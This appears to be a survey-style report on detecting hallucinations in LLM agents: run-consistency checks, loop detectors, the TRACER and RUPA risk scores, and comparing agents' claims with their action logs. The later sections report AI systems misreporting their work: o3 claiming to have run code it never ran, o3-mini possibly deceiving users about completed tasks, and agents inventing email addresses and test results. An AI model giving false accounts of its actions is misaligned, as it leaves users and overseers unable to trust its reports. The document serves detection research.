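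Disagreement between runs also predicted errors better than the confidence the models stated after each run did. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two predicted errors no better than disagreement alone.

Three runs are a very small sample, however. Mehta derives a general bound on the difference between an agent's observed and true rates of agreement. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. At that confidence level, three matching answers show only that the agent gives that answer at least 22% of the time, and the answer may still be wrong.

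### Task difficulty as a rival explanation

Some questions are hard for every model. An agent may try more paths on them and also fail more often, in which case the number of paths would mainly measure difficulty. Mehta tested this by grouping the questions according to the average accuracy of all four models. Within the 132 easiest questions, the gap in accuracy between few paths and many paths shrank considerably:

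| Model | Gap on all questions | Gap on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 points | 16.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 points | 11.2 points |

A second analysis controlled for difficulty as a continuous variable. The correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. The link therefore "survives controls for task difficulty", in the abstract's words, for only three models, and it is weak for two of them. However, the difficulty score includes each model's own results, so controlling for it may remove part of a genuine effect.

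On the hardest questions, agreement was often misleading. In 61 cases, a model took at most two paths on a hard question, and the software marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of these 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", and the rest were consistent errors. With a more forgiving measure of correctness, questions with few paths again had higher accuracy than questions with many.

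A warning that mainly tracks difficulty can still be useful, since users usually don't know in advance which questions are hard. But it will be of little use when all the tasks are about equally difficult. The results also come mostly from one benchmark with a fixed set of documents and three tools. Mehta repeated the runs on 50 programming tasks and found that the models ranked in the same order by how much their step counts varied. This shows that variability is a fairly stable property of a model, but Mehta did not compare it with success on those tasks.

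### When different paths are equally good

Two runs can take different paths because one has gone wrong or because both paths work. For example, one run may search Carlisle's census and another its baptism registers, and both may find Averill's father. Yagubyan tested which kinds of variation are harmful by running six models ten times on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Across runs, the similarity of tool sequences averaged 0.87 and the consistency of tool arguments averaged 0.69.

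Runs succeeded more often when the agent called tools in a similar order each time. For combinations of model and task where the similarity in tool order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% for the rest. The consistency of tool arguments had no significant relationship with success, because many differences were harmless. For example, the measure counted "Alice" and "alice" as different, but the tools treated them as the same name.

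The scoring partly accounts for this result. One criterion for success was using every required tool, so a run that skipped a tool lowered both tool similarity and the success rate. The study also did not control for difficulty, and tasks with deliberately vague instructions had lower consistency on both measures. Its conclusion that variation in arguments is "benign" should not be extended to research tasks, where the argument is often a search query. Mehta found that an agent's first query largely determined its later path.

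Even large differences in the order of actions may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. A detector that flags every unusual path would penalize this flexibility, so differences in final answers are usually easier to interpret than differences in paths.

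### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeated runs also fail to expose an agent that misreads its task the same way every time. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) studied this on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Four models each attempted every task five times, and a patch counted as a fix if it passed the project's own tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches and no fix |
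|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

The last column counts what the paper calls silent semantic failures. In one of these tasks, software for astronomers converted one type of data to another without telling the user, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way and also failed all five times.

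The five patches for such a task had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches for unrelated tasks. This comparison is weak because any two attempts to fix the same bug will have something in common. The paper calls the wrong patches "nearly identical", but on average they shared only 36% to 67% of their distinct code tokens. The last column of the table can also include tasks with five different wrong patches. The column therefore counts repeated task failures, only some of which are agent versions of the self-consistent errors found in question answering.

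Steady behaviour did not indicate correct work in this study either. GPT-5's step counts varied less than Gemini's, but GPT-5 fixed fewer bugs. Claude had the steadiest step counts and fixed the most bugs, but its patches differed more from run to run than any other model's.

Prompts designed to prevent misreadings had little effect. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing changed its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first gave 44.0%. An agent that has misunderstood a report can still clearly explain the wrong bug or write a test for it. Comparing results with a second model offers some protection, since 16 tasks caused silent failures in only one of the four models. But seven tasks caused them in at least three, so agreement between models would not have been reliable evidence of success on those tasks.

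### Checking each action before it happens

Instead of comparing finished runs, a system can compare several proposals for the next action and carry one out only if they agree. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, do this for a system that helps security staff respond to cyberattacks:

1. The model proposes several possible next actions. The experiments used three.
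2. For each action, the model predicts how much time the recovery would still take afterwards, measured as a number of further actions.
3. The software calculates a consistency score, λ = exp(−β × V), where V is the variance of the predictions and β sets how quickly the score falls.
4. If λ is above a threshold γ, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains.
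5. After abstaining, it collects feedback on the action it would have chosen, from an expert or from a test in a virtual copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the prompt and starts again at step 1.

The experiments used β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9. If the three predictions are 5, 5 and 5, the variance is 0 and λ is 1. If they are 5, 5 and 6, the variance is about 0.22 and λ is 0.82, so the system abstains. With whole-number predictions, the system answers only if all three are identical.

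The score compares predicted outcomes, not the actions themselves. A proposal to disconnect the mail server and a proposal to disconnect the database count as consistent if the model predicts the same recovery time for both. The same model generates the proposals and the predictions, so an error about the attack can affect both.

Hammar and colleagues also define hallucination more broadly than most studies do. They count an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task, assuming the agent makes the best possible choices afterwards. Examples include patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down an unrelated server.

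To set the threshold, they collected 100 sets of proposals for which a person had judged the chosen action to be hallucinated. For a risk limit of 5%, their formula sets the threshold at the 96th lowest consistency score in this collection. They prove that a new set of proposals leading to a hallucinated action then has at most a 5% chance of passing, if all the sets, including the new one, are drawn independently from the same distribution.

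The guarantee limits the share of hallucinated actions that pass, but hallucinations can make up a larger share of the actions that the system carries out. Suppose 40 of 100 chosen actions are hallucinated and 60 are sound. If 5% of the hallucinated actions pass, along with 18 of the sound ones, the system carries out 20 actions, of which two, or 10%, are hallucinated.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. A new type of attack may produce proposals unlike those in the collection, and successive decisions in one incident are not independent, because each depends on what came before. Retrying after feedback also gives hallucinated actions more chances to pass. If the model kept proposing them and each set had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing within three attempts would be about 14%. Good feedback should lower that chance, but the proof covers only a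 single set of proposals.

In tests on 25 recorded incidents, removing the abstention step raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The full system needed 12.0 actions on average to recover, while the best of three larger models needed 16.2. The system's model had extra training for this task, so the abstention result is better evidence for the consistency check than the comparison with larger models. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary.

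### Side effects and changing tools

An advantage of checking proposals is that nothing happens until the system chooses an action. Complete runs can cause harm if they use real tools. An agent that issues a refund in each of three runs issues three refunds, and Yagubyan also mentions duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events. The experiments avoided this problem because Yagubyan used simulated tools and, in the coding study, every run started with a fresh copy of the software in an isolated container.

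A deployed agent often has no copy of its environment to work on, and nobody can take back an email to a customer after the check finds that two runs disagree. One option is to restrict the repeated runs to reading information and stop each one before its first irreversible action. The system can then compare the proposed actions and carry out one of them. This comparison does not test anything the agent would do after that action, so a long task may need several checks.

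Shared tools also make the runs depend on each other. If the first run cancels a booking, the second will find no booking to cancel, and their final answers will differ even though neither is false. Runs can also agree on a false answer if the first saves a false claim, such as "Averill came from Derby", to a shared notebook and later runs copy it, as agents that exchange messages can. Mehta's bound on agreement assumes independent runs, and in the HotpotQA study each run searched the same unchanging documents.

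Live sources can change even if the agent does nothing. If a search engine returns a new page in the third run, a different answer in that run may be a correct response to new information. Rabanser and colleagues changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned, and most models still completed nearly as many tasks as before. Those changes left the facts intact, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond when a source's content changes.

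Saving each tool's output and returning it when a later run makes the same call keeps the evidence constant, but only for calls that an earlier run has made. In the Averill example, run 2 could reuse everything from run 1, but run 3 would need a live search of the Carlisle registers.

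## Warning signs inside a single run

Repeating a run takes a lot of compute and can do damage if its tools act on real systems. Looking for warning signs in the trajectory the agent has already produced takes less. The best-known signs are repeated actions, lack of progress, replies that do not fit a tool's output, and ignored error messages. Confabulation can cause any of these, but so can ordinary events.

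| Sign | How a confabulation could cause it | How it could arise harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | The agent invents a file name and keeps trying to open the file | The agent keeps checking whether a long calculation has finished |
| Lack of progress | The agent looks through archive after archive for a document it made up | The document exists but is hard to find |
| Reply does not fit the tool's output | A search returns a baptism in Carlisle, and the agent reports one in Derby | The agent relies on a better source that it read earlier |
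| Ignored error message | A database query fails, and the agent makes up the missing figure | The query was optional, or the agent already had the figure |

When an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the rest of the log sometimes shows why. If the file name appears nowhere earlier in the log, the agent probably guessed it. If the agent copied the name from a directory listing, someone has more likely moved or deleted the file.

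### Loops and lack of progress

Repeated actions are the easiest sign to detect. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software computes a short fingerprint from the name and arguments of each tool call. The software then looks for matches among the 20 most recent calls, which catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added this check because agents kept making identical calls, such as trying to read a file that did not exist.

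Changing one character of a call changes its fingerprint, so this check misses an agent that keeps rewording a failed search. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of loop in 1,575 runs of a stock-market application. Looking for explicit loops in the record of calls gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.08, comparing the meaning of the generated content gave 0.28, and combining the two methods gave 0.72. The combined method found 86% of the loops, but 38% of its alarms were false.

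Some loops come from the software around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for feedback paths with no effective limit on repetition, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. An agent in one of these loops can repeat a call indefinitely even if everything the model has written is true.

Returning to an earlier point can be harmless, as when an agent opens the wrong page, goes back and tries another link. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, therefore separates cycles from loops. A cycle is a sequence of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state. A loop is a cycle that the agent immediately repeats, and the loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeats. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, five of which are consecutive clicks on a button that does nothing.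 The first click is a cycle because it leaves the state unchanged. The other four repeat it, so the loop ratio is 40%.

The table shows results for six of the 17 models on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 500 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Loop ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 25.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 22.6% | 35.7% |
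| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.0% | 36.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed more than half of the tasks but almost never looped, so a loop detector would have missed nearly all of its failures. GLM-4-32B and Phi-4-reasoning solved similar shares of the tasks, although one hardly looped and the other spent over a third of its actions on loops. The strongest models looped least, which suggests that looping will become rarer as agents improve.

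Runs that contain loops often fail. *TIDE* also analysed recorded runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards solving more tasks in fewer steps. UI-TARS-72B, an agent built to operate graphical interfaces, scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since hard tasks give an agent more opportunities both to loop and to fail. Clicks made up 31% to 57% of the looping actions, depending on the agent. *TIDE* interprets this as a sign that agents were struggling to locate buttons on the screen, which is a perception error rather than an invented fact.

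*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a similar association in a task where a model controls a body, with a correlation of −0.69 between the share of trials with loops and the success rate. Loops were also less common when the experimenters added errors to the agent's observations. An agent that sees exactly the same situation again may tend to choose the same action, even without a false belief, and the errors may have broken this repetition.

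Token probabilities are a poor guide to loops. *TIDE* found that the entropy of actions was much lower inside loops than elsewhere, and it attributes this to overconfidence. A repeated action is also easy to predict because the log already contains it. A detector that flags only high entropy will therefore rate a loop as one of the safest parts of the run.

### How TRACER combines the signs

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine token probabilities with signs of repetition and mismatch. They designed their score for conversations in which both the agent and the user can act, as in τ²-bench. It has five steps:

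1. **Surprise.** The software computes −ln p for each token in a message, where p is the token's probability, and averages the results over content words. It leaves out common words such as "the", numbers, and any token whose probability is above a set threshold.
2. **Repetition.** It compares each agent message with the agent's recent ones. For each pair, it multiplies similarity of meaning by overlap of content words, and it keeps the highest product.
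3. **Gaps.** It measures the distance in meaning between each tool call and its output, and between each agent message and the user's reply.
4. **Risk of a step.** It multiplies the repetition score and the gaps by separate weights. The risk of the step is the highest of these values and the surprise.
5. **Risk of the run.** It averages the riskiest steps, then takes a weighted average of that result and the single riskiest step.

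Suppose a message has ten tokens. Three are content words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model was almost certain of the other seven. The average surprise is about 1.54 over the three content words but only 0.46 over all ten tokens. Filtering therefore stops predictable words from diluting the signal. However, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that harmless formatting choices can also cause jumps in token entropy, so filtering does not remove every irrelevant source of surprise.

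Leaving numbers out of the surprise score makes confabulations harder to catch, because many of them are dates, prices or reference numbers. If an agent invents a refund of £84, the digits add nothing to the score.

To detect repetition, the software multiplies two measures of how alike two messages are, similarity and overlap. It represents each message as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Overlap is the number of content words the messages share divided by the number of distinct content words in the two together. An agent that repeats a failed search in almost the same words might score 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86. An agent that works through a list of different cities might produce messages that are just as similar in meaning but share fewer words, and score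 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29. Using either measure alone could confuse a legitimate list with a loop, but the product distinguishes them.

Short tool calls are harder to tell apart. "Open order 4471" and "Open order 4472" have the same content words once the software removes the numbers, so their overlap is 1. An agent that checks a customer's orders one by one would therefore look stuck. An agent that repeats a failed search in entirely different words would have a low overlap and could appear to be making progress.

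Last, TRACER combines the risks of the individual steps into a score that gives most weight to the riskiest ones. Suppose a run has ten steps, three with risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and seven with a risk of 0.2. The plain average is 0.35. If TRACER averages only the riskiest 30% of steps, it gets 0.70, and averaging that with the highest risk gives a score of 0.80. This weighting makes sense if a single bad step can ruin a task. But a long run has more chances to contain one unusually high value, so the score may partly reflect length.

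### Whether the gap measures incoherence

TRACER defines the gap between a tool call and its output as one minus their cosine similarity. But a call and a good output often have little in common. For example, a request for the details of order 4471 should return product names, an address and a payment method. The message "No details found for order 4471" is closer to the wording of the request, so it may produce a smaller gap even though the call failed.

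Similarity of meaning is also a weak test for contradiction. "Your flight leaves at 9:40" and "Your flight leaves at 19:40" contradict each other, but their embeddings are likely to be close because they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words.

The more serious problem for detecting hallucinations is that the formula compares the tool call with its output, although the paper introduces the gap as a mismatch between a tool's feedback and the agent's later statements. If a tool's output shows that a flight is full but the agent tells the user that seats are available, the tool gap is the same as if the agent had reported the result correctly. Finding invented tool results and false reports of actions requires comparing the agent's claims with the log.

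Even so, the gap between calls and outputs seems to help predict failure. When Tayebati and colleagues fitted TRACER's weights on runs labelled as successes or failures, the weights tended to favour this gap. But it may predict failure for reasons other than incoherence. For example, agents may use certain tools mostly in difficult tasks, and the outputs of those tools may look unlike the calls. Researchers could test this by swapping the outputs of correct calls to the same tool and checking whether the gap grows, but the paper does not include this test.

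### How well TRACER predicted failure

The test used three domains of τ²-bench, and a run counted as a failure if it did not meet the benchmark's conditions for solving the task. The table shows TRACER's AUROC, with the best score from four other methods in brackets. Those methods were token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy and SAUP, an earlier method that gives more weight to uncertainty at critical steps.

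| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 (0.603) | 0.673 (0.556) | 0.691 (0.651) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.725 (0.666) | 0.707 (0.533) | 0.809 (0.673) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.742 (0.541) | 0.689 (0.620) | 0.765 (0.686) |

TRACER came first in all nine cases, but the margins are uncertain. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, and if half failed, an AUROC of 0.735 would have a standard error of about 0.07. TRACER also used labelled runs to fit its weights, information that simple measures such as token entropy do not use.

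The other methods did not include a simple step count, which would have shown how much of the result comes from the length of the run. Such baselines can be hard to beat. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

Taking the highest risk at each step predicted failure better than adding the risks together, but the advantage was less than 0.02 in six of the nine cases. For GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, signals from the simulated user's turns alone predicted failure better (AUROC 0.725) than signals from the agent's turns (0.602). Signals from the user's turns can help predict that a conversation will go badly, but they do not show that the agent invented anything.

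The paper also claims that TRACER gives early warnings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, TRACER flagged 97.3% of the failed runs within the first fifth of their length, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy. But this measure counts only failed runs, so a detector that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would score 100%. Without the share of successful runs that TRACER also flagged, the figures do not show whether its early alarms are useful.

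### How RUPA passes risk between steps

TRACER scores each step separately and then combines the scores. This ignores how the steps depend on each other, even though an early mistake matters only if the agent later relies on it. RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), presented in *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tries to represent these dependencies. It turns the trajectory into a graph whose nodes are instructions, reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, then links each step to earlier ones and passes risk along the links.

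There are seven types of link. Six have a default strength:

| Link | What it connects the current step to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A similar earlier action or piece of reasoning | 0.95 |
| Feedback | An observation that is empty or contains words such as "error", "failed" or "timeout" | 0.85 |
| Latest | The most recent observation or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Progression | Reasoning that the step continues, with cues such as "next" or "verify" | 0.65 |
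| Parallel | An alternative approach, with cues such as "instead" or "try" | 0.45 |
| Sequential | The step immediately before | 0.35 |

The seventh type, goal alignment, connects the step to the original task. It adds more risk when the step is less similar in meaning to the task.

Each node also has its own risk. For the agent's messages, this is the entropy of the token probabilities. For observations, it depends on signs such as failed calls, empty results and conflicting feedback. A link's weight is its strength multiplied by a reliability factor for its type, and this weight falls by 20% for each additional step of distance. RUPA estimates the reliability factors from how much each type of link varies across training runs, so it does not require labels showing which runs succeeded.

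Suppose a step looks confident, with a risk of its own of 0.1. It has a feedback link to a tool error one step earlier, with a risk of 0.9, and a progression link to some reasoning two steps earlier, with a risk of 0.2. If the reliability factors are 1 and we leave out goal alignment, the calculation is as follows:

1. The link weights are 0.85 and 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52.
2. The weighted average of the earlier risks is (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.2) / 1.37 ≈ 0.63.
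3. A separate average of all earlier risks, which gives less weight to older steps, is 0.60.
4. The inherited risk is 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.60 ≈ 0.62.
5. Adding the step's own risk gives 0.72.

The step therefore scores as risky even though the model was confident when writing it. This is appropriate if the agent ignored the error, but less so if it read the error and fixed the problem. Error messages are often a normal part of programming. A developer may run a test to see it fail before changing the code, and the word "failed" in the output would create a feedback link.

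Adding inherited risk to a step's own risk also makes scores rise over time. If every step has its own risk of 0.1 and is linked only to the previous step, the first three scores are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, even though nothing has gone wrong. RUPA, like TRACER, may therefore partly measure the length of a run.

### The case for RUPA

Ma and colleagues motivate the method with a preliminary study of Qwen3.5-27B on τ²-bench. Stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks, which is close to chance. The probability of the generated text had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301. Ma and colleagues describe these as close to random too, but both are far below 0.5. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.795 and 0.699, making this simple measure a fairly good detector. The low values could be due to an error in the direction of the score, or to the length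 of the runs, because longer texts have lower total probabilities. In the main experiment, the same type of measure reached 0.547 for this model on τ²-bench, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The team then picked out the step with the highest risk score in each failed run. These steps averaged 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation. This is weak evidence that repetition and stagnation cause failure, or even distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because the analysis left out successful runs. Also, if repetition raises the risk score, the steps with the highest scores will tend to be repetitive.

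The main experiment, which is more informative, used six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks done through a computer's command line) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant that often require web searches). Ma and colleagues also retested TRACER with its published code. The table shows AUROCs for predicting failure, averaged over the three benchmarks. The comparison also includes SAUP and UProp, which estimates uncertainty from how the agent's choice of action varies across sampled paths.

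| Model | Token entropy | TRACER | Best method other than RUPA | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.608 (TRACER) | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.629 | 0.629 (TRACER) | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.761 (SAUP) | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.842 (SAUP) | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.525 | 0.567 (UProp) | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.694 (TRACER) | 0.718 |

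RUPA had the highest average for every model, but it beat the next best method by only about 0.02 on average. The choice of model mattered much more. Plain token entropy predicted Gemma4-31B's failures better than RUPA predicted those of any model outside the Gemma family.

The paper claims that RUPA had the best results on all benchmarks and model families, but by its own figures another method had a higher AUROC in four of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was for GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. On Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA scored 0.500 for the same model, which is no better than chance.

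TRACER did worse in this retest than in its original test. On τ²-bench, its AUROC ranged from 0.528 to 0.763, and it did worse than token entropy for Gemma4-31B. Its large lead over token entropy in the original study did not carry over to the new models. Because the two tests used different models, the retest does not show that the original results were wrong. TRACER may also have been at a disadvantage if the retest used weights fitted to other models.

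The graph seems to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, removing it lowered the average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.678, and replacing its links with random ones lowered it to 0.681. RUPA also reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on GAIA runs where the model's token entropy was low and so could not separate failures from successes. This is the strongest evidence that relations between steps carry information that local confidence does not capture, though it comes from a subset of one model's runs on one benchmark.

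To test partial runs, Ma and colleagues cut trajectories off after a fixed number of steps or a fixed percentage of their length. RUPA's curves were above those of the other methods, especially when only a small or moderate part of the run was available. The test covered only MiniMax-M2.7, on GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2. While a run is still in progress, its final length is unknown, so the results for fixed numbers of steps are more relevant in practice. RUPA's first place among these methods is compatible with *Last Step Matters* (2026), which found that uncertainty in the middle of long research tasks was of limited use for predicting failure.

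Even a modest score can help an agent choose between actions. In another experiment, the agent sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate was 10.5% with random selection, 14.3% with TRACER and 21.3% with RUPA. On GAIA, RUPA raised the rate from 26.1% to 29.7%.

Stopping or redirecting an agent after an alarm is riskier, because a false alarm can turn a success into a failure. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 measures of uncertainty to detect failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The AUROC was at most 0.73, in the same range as TRACER and RUPA. Intervening at a random step in runs that would have succeeded lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for a Gemma model and 0.32 for a Qwen model.

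### When a confabulation leaves no sign

The tests of TRACER and RUPA measured task failure, and neither study labelled hallucinations. Flagging an invented detail in a successful run lowered a detector's score. The AUROCs above therefore do not show how many hallucinations either method would catch.

The first Averill example shows why the number could be low. The agent wrongly guessed that Averill came from Derby, but none of the four warning signs appeared. It repeated no action, every step brought it closer to an answer, the tools returned what it asked for without errors, and its reply matched the entry it had opened.

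Surprise is the only part of TRACER that could react, and only if the software scores the agent's thoughts as well as its messages and tool calls. If the model gave "Derby" a probability of 30%, the surprise for that word would be 1.20. At 90%, it would be 0.11, or TRACER might leave the word out because its probability was above the threshold.

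## Checking an agent's claims against the record of what it did

A false statement can conflict with the log even if the run shows none of these warning signs. The most direct way to find such conflicts is to look for the log entry that should support each of the agent's statements.

### How the comparison works

The check has three steps:

1. Split the agent's report into separate claims about what it did or found.
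2. For each claim, look for the log entry that would settle it, such as the tool call it describes or the output it cites.
3. Mark the claim as supported if the entry agrees with it, contradicted if the entry conflicts with it, or absent if there is no such entry.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that reads dates. The log contains four steps:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
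| 1 | Open the date parser | The program's code |
| 2 | Change line 40 | File saved |
| 3 | Run the parser tests | 12 tests passed |
| 4 | Report to the user | None; the run ends |

The agent reports that it changed line 40, that all 14 parser tests pass, and that it ran the integration tests without failures.

| Claim | Log entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| It changed line 40 | Step 2 | Supported |
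| All 14 parser tests pass | Step 3, which lists 12 tests | Contradicted |
| It ran the integration tests, and they passed | None | Absent |

The third claim is the most serious, because the agent never ran those tests. Software can catch it by searching the log for the test command, and needs an LLM judge only when a claim and its log entry use different words. The order of the entries also matters, because if the agent had changed another line after step 3, the test results would no longer support a claim about the finished program.

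This comparison can catch a false report that the agent would repeat in every run, which a consistency check would miss because it relies on disagreement between runs. It can also catch the guess about Thomas Averill that produced no warning signs, if it covers the agent's thoughts as well as its final answer. "Averill came from Derby" appears in the first thought, and nothing the agent had read supports it. But a claim without support in the record may still be true. An agent that writes "Carlisle is in the north of England" may be using correct knowledge from its training, and a check that flagged every such statement would raise many false alarms.

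### False reports in practice

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in these tests. In one conversation, it gave the user a supposed prime number and claimed to have tested it with a program. The number was not prime, and when challenged, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

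The wording of an agent's claim about what it did does not show whether the claim is true. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the released models could use Python, so "I ran this in Python" might be true in one conversation and false in another. A log of tool calls shows whether the model ran Python in a given conversation.

Checking a claim against the log can show that it is false, but not why the model made it. Halstead and Westover describe o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, claiming to have completed tasks it could not do. They argue that its written reasoning often revealed deliberate deception, but that in models that do not reason in writing first, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deception.

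More recent models have also made false statements while working as agents. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Before an agent sends an email, software could flag any address that does not appear earlier in the log. The figures do not separate false reports of actions from other errors, so they do not show how often the agents made such reports.

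In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured hallucinated actions more systematically. They counted an action as hallucinated if it was unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or the current observation. They ran agents in six simulated environments, found moments where the agents tended to go wrong, and saved snapshots of everything the model could see at those points. They then gave each model the same snapshots, and an LLM judge scored the next action it chose.

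In one snapshot, an agent has to tell two colleagues about their passwords. It tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the window still shows Mike Chen. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's details to Mike. A claims check would count this belief as contradicted by the log. In another snapshot, a manager asks how long some code repositories will be offline. The agent answers one to two weeks, although nothing in its instructions or log gives a duration.

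The models hallucinated in 25.7% to 44.2% of the snapshots. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the lowest rate, but it did not complete the whole test because some snapshots were too long for it. Rates were 35% to 65% when the user's goal was impossible, and at most 15% when the only difficulty was a distracting pop-up. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose risky moments, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The study did not measure how well hallucinations can be detected afterwards.

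### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Finding a false claim in the final report does not show where the error began. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can identify the step responsible for a wrong answer. It divides agent hallucinations into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the step that human annotators chose and one judge's verdict.

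| Kind | Example | Responsible step | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent's plan assumes that Elsevier published a paper, and its searches follow that guess | 1 | Qwen3-32B blamed step 4 |
| Retrieval | The agent trusts a search snippet that wrongly says Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics | 3 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet blamed the final answer |
| Reasoning | The agent correctly calculates 0.3888, then converts it to the wrong fraction | 5 | GPT-5 correctly chose step 5 |
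| Human interaction | The agent accepts a user's claim that a rockhopper penguin is a king penguin | 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 blamed step 10 |
| Tool use | The agent calls a function that releases a brake pedal, which the task did not require | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro found no hallucination |

In three of these cases, the judge blamed the step that stated the wrong conclusion instead of the one that introduced the error.

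A simple comparison with the log would catch only some of these errors. It would catch the guess about Elsevier, which nothing in the log supports, and the wrong fraction, which contradicts the decimal. But the claims about Sweden and the penguin would pass as supported, because the log contains both the snippet and the user's message. The brake pedal call is an action rather than a claim, so the check would have to compare it with the task.

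Liu and colleagues consider a run that ends in a wrong answer. If replacing step *t* with a correct version and letting the agent redo everything after it would make the answer right, *t* belongs to the set of hallucinated steps, H. The responsible step is the earliest one in that set, *t\** = min H. In the Averill example it is step 1, because replacing Derby with Carlisle would lead the agent to the right register, even though the false statement about the father does not appear until step 3.

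The definition works best when there is a single error. Suppose an agent misreads two figures and adds them up. If it still misreads one figure after someone corrects the other, no single correction produces the right total, and H is empty. The annotators also traced errors backwards by reading each trajectory, with help from solutions and suggestions written by language models, rather than by rerunning the agents. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases, even though they knew the right answers.

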